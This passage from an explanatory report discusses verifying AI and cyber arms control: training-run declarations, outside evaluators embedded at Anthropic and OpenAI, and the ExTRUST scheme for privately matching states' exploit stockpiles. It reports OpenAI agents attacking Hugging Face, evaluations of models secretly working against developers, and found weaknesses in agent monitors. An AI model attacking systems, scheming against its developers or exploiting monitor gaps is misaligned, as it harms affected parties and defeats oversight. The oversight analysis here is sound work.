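| Test results | With each new model, and whenever testers find better methods | Repeated tests by outsiders |

Like a short-lived exploit, a training run can start and end between two reports. If a run lasts two months and states report only what is under way on the reporting date, a list made every six months has a one in three chance of including it. States could instead list every run since the last report, but inspectors would then need a way to check runs that had already ended.

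In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for occasional inspections to cover the months between visits. Chips in data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they were working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could later compare the snapshots with those records.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner had used 1% of its chips for a secret run, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The method only works if the owner can't alter the chips' logs. Someone would also have to track chips from the factory, because inspectors could otherwise miss a hidden data centre as easily as a hidden missile plant.

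Anthropic's recent models show how quickly a list of models would go out of date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training in 2026, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. A list dated 1 July would have omitted all three, and six-monthly updates would not have added them until January.

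Test results go out of date at least as fast, because they describe particular models. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of models it had in mid-July. METR reviewed the section on AI that speeds up AI research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

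A current result may also mean less than it seems to. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to generalize results beyond the settings in which testers tried the model. Two states could therefore declare the same score for models that behave quite differently in real use.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

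AI's closest equivalent to the inspectors at Votkinsk is a scheme the companies set up themselves. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside audits or evaluations.

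Anthropic moved first, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risk but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators get less, including SecureBio, a biosecurity group that is reviewing one chapter of a report and needs approval to publish.

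OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

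Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with employees who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

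The publication rules matter as much as access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

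The inspectors at Votkinsk worked for a rival government and had a treaty right to be there. None of these evaluators comes from a rival government, and the AI companies choose them and can end the arrangement. Some evaluators also have other business with the companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consultancy that was already its commercial partner, for its evaluation work. The scheme may reassure the American public, but China would have little reason to accept METR's word about an American company, or the United States to accept a Chinese evaluator's.

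### What continuous monitoring costs

METR's first large study inside Anthropic shows how secrecy can limit what outsiders learn. METR spent 11 weeks there, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic says this work began before the September pledge and is separate from it. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

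In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

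That argument is self-interested but hard to dismiss, because nobody can withdraw a training method once it is published. An inspector at Votkinsk could do his job without learning how to build a better missile, but an evaluator who wants to know why a model is improving has to look at the methods responsible. Secrecy would be a much bigger problem if the evaluator worked for a rival state.

Resident inspectors are also a practical burden. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, which covers both plants, reports that a Soviet colonel at Magna met American officers daily in the first weeks to discuss inspection procedures, site preparations and housing. Some questions took more than a year to resolve. An AI company changes its systems far more often than a missile plant changes its gate, so such questions would keep coming up.

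False alarms are another problem, especially if software does the monitoring. If a monitor checks 10,000 computing jobs a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 3,650 false alarms a year. If the owner breaks the rules once that year, inspectors have to find one real case among 3,651, and each check may require the owner to reveal confidential work. Soviet inspectors at Magna could ignore any vehicle too short to hold a missile, but there is no equally simple test for AI training jobs.

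Raising the monitor's threshold would reduce false alarms but let more violations through, and monitors already miss some. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

### The case for counting things that change slowly

These drawbacks make it attractive to declare slow-changing inputs instead. A list of data centres and chips will still be mostly right six months later. Other states can check part of it by satellite, and a chip is just as useful after a rival learns where it is. The equivalent inputs for exploits would be budgets and staff. An agency with 50 exploit developers in January will probably have about 50 in July.

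Inputs are a less reliable guide to capabilities when the link between the two changes. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively estimates that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. A rival that tracked only Anthropic's chips would have expected about one year's progress in the year to October 2026, while METR's central estimate is about two years' progress.

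The error may be smaller than that. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and fall to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. The tests also favour tasks with clear answers. But even at 1.4 times, a forecast based on chips alone would fall almost five months further behind every year. AI is also weakening the link between staff numbers and exploits, now that one researcher with a $25 share of a subscription can find a way into WordPress.

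Chip counts are more reliable as an upper limit on the size of a training run. A country with 10,000 chips can't do a training run that needs 100,000 at once unless it rents the rest abroad. States could declare chips once or twice a year and report each large model when its training ends. They would then need continuous access only to the largest data centres, where a hidden run would matter most.

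## ExTRUST, a proposal to shrink exploit stockpiles without revealing them

Two rival states may secretly hold exploits for the same flaw. Both might prefer to have it patched, but neither can ask about it without revealing its own exploit. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for states to find such overlaps. Each state enters coded descriptions of its flaws into a joint computation and learns only which of its flaws at least one other state also holds. It can then report those flaws to the software's makers.

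The proposal assumes that states know an unpatched flaw endangers their own computers too. It also assumes that they value an exploit less once another state has it, because they can no longer be sure it will work. ExTRUST doesn't count anyone's exploits, so there is no count to go out of date. But it can't make a state enter every exploit it has, and Reinhold and colleagues did not test whether two experts would describe the same flaw in the same way.

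### Describing a flaw so that two lists match

A computer can match two coded entries only if they are identical. Free text would fail, since two people rarely describe a flaw in exactly the same words. Reinhold and colleagues start from the format of a public vulnerability database and keep three pieces of information:

1. The type of mistake, from a standard catalogue of weakness classes.
2. The affected product, from a standard list of names.
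3. The name of the function (a named block of code) that contains the flaw.

An entry for the missing password check in Ledgerbox might read "missing authentication, Ledgerbox, print document". A flaw that affects several products needs a separate entry for each. The state's computer then turns every entry into a hash, a code of fixed length. The same entry always gives the same hash, and nobody can calculate the entry from the hash.

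In an early version, the states shared their hashes on a blockchain, a tamper-resistant record that every participant keeps a copy of. Reinhold and colleagues point out that a rival can guess an entry, hash the guess and look for the result in its own copy without the others noticing. There are only about 270 million combinations of weakness class and product, so a rival could try them all.

Function names protect against guessing much less when a program is open source, because anyone can read them. If names consist of up to three English words, a rival who doesn't know them faces about 2^81 possible entries, far too many to try. But if an open-source program has 5,000 functions and the catalogue has about 500 weakness classes, a rival interested in that program has only 2.5 million entries to try.

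### How two states can compare lists in secret

The full design keeps the hashes secret as well. It uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing that data to each other. Each party learns only the result that a trusted referee would have announced after seeing everyone's lists. Reinhold and colleagues doubt that all states would accept a real referee, even one at the United Nations. They also rejected chips that seal off a calculation from the rest of the computer, because states would have to trust the country that made them.

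A toy example shows the basic idea. Suppose states A and B each have one flaw, and both hashes are 0110.

- A picks a random number, 1011, and sends it to B. A keeps 1101, which has a 1 wherever the random number differs from the hash.
- B picks 0011, sends it to A and keeps 0101.
- Each state now has two numbers and marks where they differ. A gets 1110 from 1101 and 0011. B gets 1110 from 1011 and 0101.

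The two results are the same, so the hashes are too. Neither state can work out the other's hash from any single number it has seen.

If the hashes had differed, exchanging the results would have shown exactly where, and each state could have worked out the other's hash. The states therefore keep the results hidden and calculate from them only whether the hashes match, which takes further messages. ExTRUST's method is more complex, but messages between the states also account for most of its running time.

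The computation compares whole lists by merging them in sorted order, which puts identical hashes next to each other. Each state attaches two random keys to every entry, one for "no match" and one for "match", and the computation publishes the key that applies. In this example, both states hold the Ledgerbox flaw.

| State | Flaw | Key for "no match" | Key for "match" | Published key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
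| A | Ledgerbox | 417 | 902 | 902 |
| A | A router | 155 | 638 | 155 |
| B | Ledgerbox | 780 | 264 | 264 |
| B | A phone | 391 | 546 | 391 |

Both states see the four published keys in random order. A recognises 902 and knows that B also has the Ledgerbox flaw, but can't tell which flaw 391 stands for. If three or more states take part, a state that finds a match can't tell which other state holds the flaw. States could also choose to report only flaws that at least three of them hold.

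Each state fills its list with random dummy entries up to a common length, which hides how many flaws it has. However, the states set that length to match the longest list, so if only two take part, the one with fewer flaws could learn how many the other has entered. They could avoid this by agreeing on a generous fixed length instead.

### Running times

Reinhold and colleagues estimated the running time with five servers and a simulated long-distance connection. The servers ran a random calculation of the same size as the real one, so the test measured how long a comparison would take but didn't compare any actual flaws.

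| Entries per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 minutes | 14 minutes | 62 minutes | 146 minutes |
| 1,000 | 4 minutes | 31 minutes | 134 minutes | 314 minutes |
| 1,500 | 7 minutes | 49 minutes | 210 minutes | 492 minutes |

These list sizes come from the paper's text, but its table of results gives 100, 500 and 1,000. The sizes in the text are probably right, because the times grow almost exactly as the paper's formula predicts for them.

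Speed is not a serious obstacle. Reinhold and colleagues expect about five states to take part in a real agreement and to run the comparison daily or weekly. Even if each state entered 38,000 flaws, about Anthropic's running total of possible flaws in open-source software, a comparison would take little more than a day if the running time kept growing at the same rate.

A much larger group of states could hand the calculation to a few servers. Neutral institutions would run them, in a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's in monitoring the Iran nuclear deal. The states would then have to trust the institutions not to collude, because together they could reconstruct every list.

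### Missing entries, guesses and false matches

The cryptography protects an honest state even if all the others try to tamper with the calculation, but it can't verify that their entries are true or complete. A state that wants to keep its best exploits will leave them out. If two states each enter a random half of their flaws, the comparison will find only about a quarter of those they share. States may be especially likely to leave out exploits they bought under a non-disclosure agreement, although these are among the most likely to match another state's.

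A state can also enter flaws it doesn't have. If each list has room for 1,500 entries, a state with 100 exploits can fill the other 1,400 places with guesses. Random guesses would rarely match a rival's entry, but informed ones might, and AI models now produce lists of suspected flaws with little effort. From a match, the state would learn that a suspected flaw is real and that a rival has it.

The same trick could make a rival give up an exploit. After seeing a match, the rival would conclude that it had lost exclusive use of the flaw and might report it, even though the guesser never had a working exploit. The public would benefit from the patch, but states that feared this trick would enter fewer flaws.

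Reinhold and colleagues describe both tricks as attacks on the blockchain version, but secure computation doesn't prevent them, because it hides the entries without checking them. They also argue that misuse would defeat the purpose of building confidence, and that states would follow the rules for their own security. This argument is hard to reconcile with their assumption that participants may be dishonest.

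Honest states could also fail to match entries for the same flaw. One expert might class the Ledgerbox flaw as missing authentication, because the program doesn't check who the visitor is, while another might class it as missing authorisation, because the program sends files the visitor has no right to see. They might also name different functions. RAND's analysts had similar trouble matching BUSBY's exploits to public reports. If two experts agreed on each of the three parts 80% of the time, independently, only about half of their entries would match.

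Adding detail to the entries would cause more missed matches, and removing it would make different flaws look the same. Reinhold and colleagues would rather miss a match than report a false one, because false matches would drive states away. They say the design prevents false matches, but their argument covers only accidental coincidences between hashes or keys. Elsewhere they accept that two different flaws can have the same entry. The whole system depends on experts independently writing matching entries for the same flaw, but Reinhold and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

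ExTRUST's designers admit that it fails one of their requirements. They wanted any state to be able to check for matches at any time without the others' consent, but secure computation needs the others to take part. In an agreement between two states, either could end the comparisons by withdrawing, much as Russia stopped New START's data exchanges. The designers also warn that several states could collude to manipulate the matches. Even without tampering, four of five participants could pool their results and work out which flaws the fifth shares with them.

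### Destroying an exploit by publishing the flaw

Reporting the flaw behind an exploit leads to a patch that stops every copy of the exploit from working on patched machines, including copies that a state has hidden or a thief has stolen. If two states hold the same exploit, either can do this alone, and the other can see that it has happened because the patch is public. Disarming a warhead, by contrast, requires taking it apart and having inspectors make sure that the owner hasn't hidden another, and publishing its design would only help other states build one.

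A match doesn't oblige anyone to report the flaw, though. Each holder may instead rush to use its exploit before the other does. A holder could also quietly protect its own networks and keep the exploit for attacks on states outside the agreement. The states would therefore need to set a short deadline for reporting matched flaws, because the design leaves that to them.

How much the arsenals would shrink depends mostly on how many flaws there are to find. Suppose two states each hold 100 exploits, drawn at random from 1,000 equally likely flaws. They would have about ten in common. If they entered all their exploits into ExTRUST, disclosed every match at once and kept finding new exploits at the same rate as before, each arsenal would settle at about 83. With 10,000 possible flaws, each would settle at about 98. If exploits had shorter shelf lives but the states had still been finding new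 ones fast enough to keep 100 each, the arsenals would settle at the same sizes, but sooner.

Losing an exploit also does limited damage to a cyber force. Reinhold and Reuter describe cyber weapons as modular, so attackers can combine an existing payload with a new exploit when the old one stops working.

Because states keep gaining and losing exploits, one comparison isn't enough. If exploits last a year on average, about 37% of the flaws that two states come to have in common would expire before a yearly comparison found them. With weekly comparisons, only about 1% would. Frequent comparisons are easier for states to accept than frequent declarations, because a comparison doesn't reveal the flaws that only one state holds.

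However, expired exploits stay in ExTRUST because states can't withdraw or change entries after submitting them. At the RAND rate, a state that always held 100 working exploits would have entered about 245 after ten years. If exploits lasted one year, it would have entered about 1,100. The comparison could handle that many, but some matches would be for flaws that no longer mattered.

Reinhold and colleagues also suggest that bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers for reporting flaws, could enter their findings into ExTRUST. This would reveal more overlaps, but it could also warn a state that one of its exploits was about to expire. A match could have given a state with a PHP2Shell exploit weeks of warning instead of a day.

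### Disclosure without a rival's cooperation

Benincasa also sees disclosing flaws as the practical form of cyber disarmament, but expects disclosure to come mainly from domestic rules. He thinks a comprehensive arms control agreement is improbable, partly because verifying it would require access to national networks that looks much like espionage. States also use the same flaws for routine intelligence work, which few of them want to limit.

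Benincasa points to the Netherlands, which in 2018 acknowledged a policy known as "melden, tenzij" ("disclose, unless"). Under it, the government discloses a flaw unless national security or law enforcement requires secrecy. Britain has acknowledged a similar review, but publishes little about its criteria or results. Most EU countries have no explicit public rules on disclosure. The EU has no authority over its members' intelligence services and can't impose such rules, so he recommends that it encourage common principles instead.

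Under domestic disclosure, a government can disclose any flaw without a partner, even one that nobody else has found. But outsiders can't see how many flaws it keeps, and it may give up an exploit that its rivals never had. ExTRUST would reduce the risk of giving up an exclusive exploit by identifying flaws that another government also holds, provided that its matches are genuine. It would also give governments evidence they lack today about how often their secret flaws overlap with those of rivals.

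Collecting reports of unpatched flaws is itself risky. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to tell authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Benincasa cites a warning from more than 50 organisations, including Google, that the rule could create a store of unpatched flaws that many public bodies could access. ExTRUST would at least avoid putting a readable list in one place.

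ExTRUST is still a research proposal, and the paper leaves a trial between real states to future work. Reinhold's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), which reprints the paper, calls the design a proof of concept in a field that is still new and little debated. The design won an award in 2022 from CROSSING, the Darmstadt research centre that helped fund it, according to the centre's *Arms Control in Cyberspace*.

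Friendly governments could run such a trial before rivals do. Two allies with a policy like the Dutch one could treat a match as a reason to disclose the vulnerability. Afterwards, they could safely show each other some of their entries to find out how many matches the system had missed.
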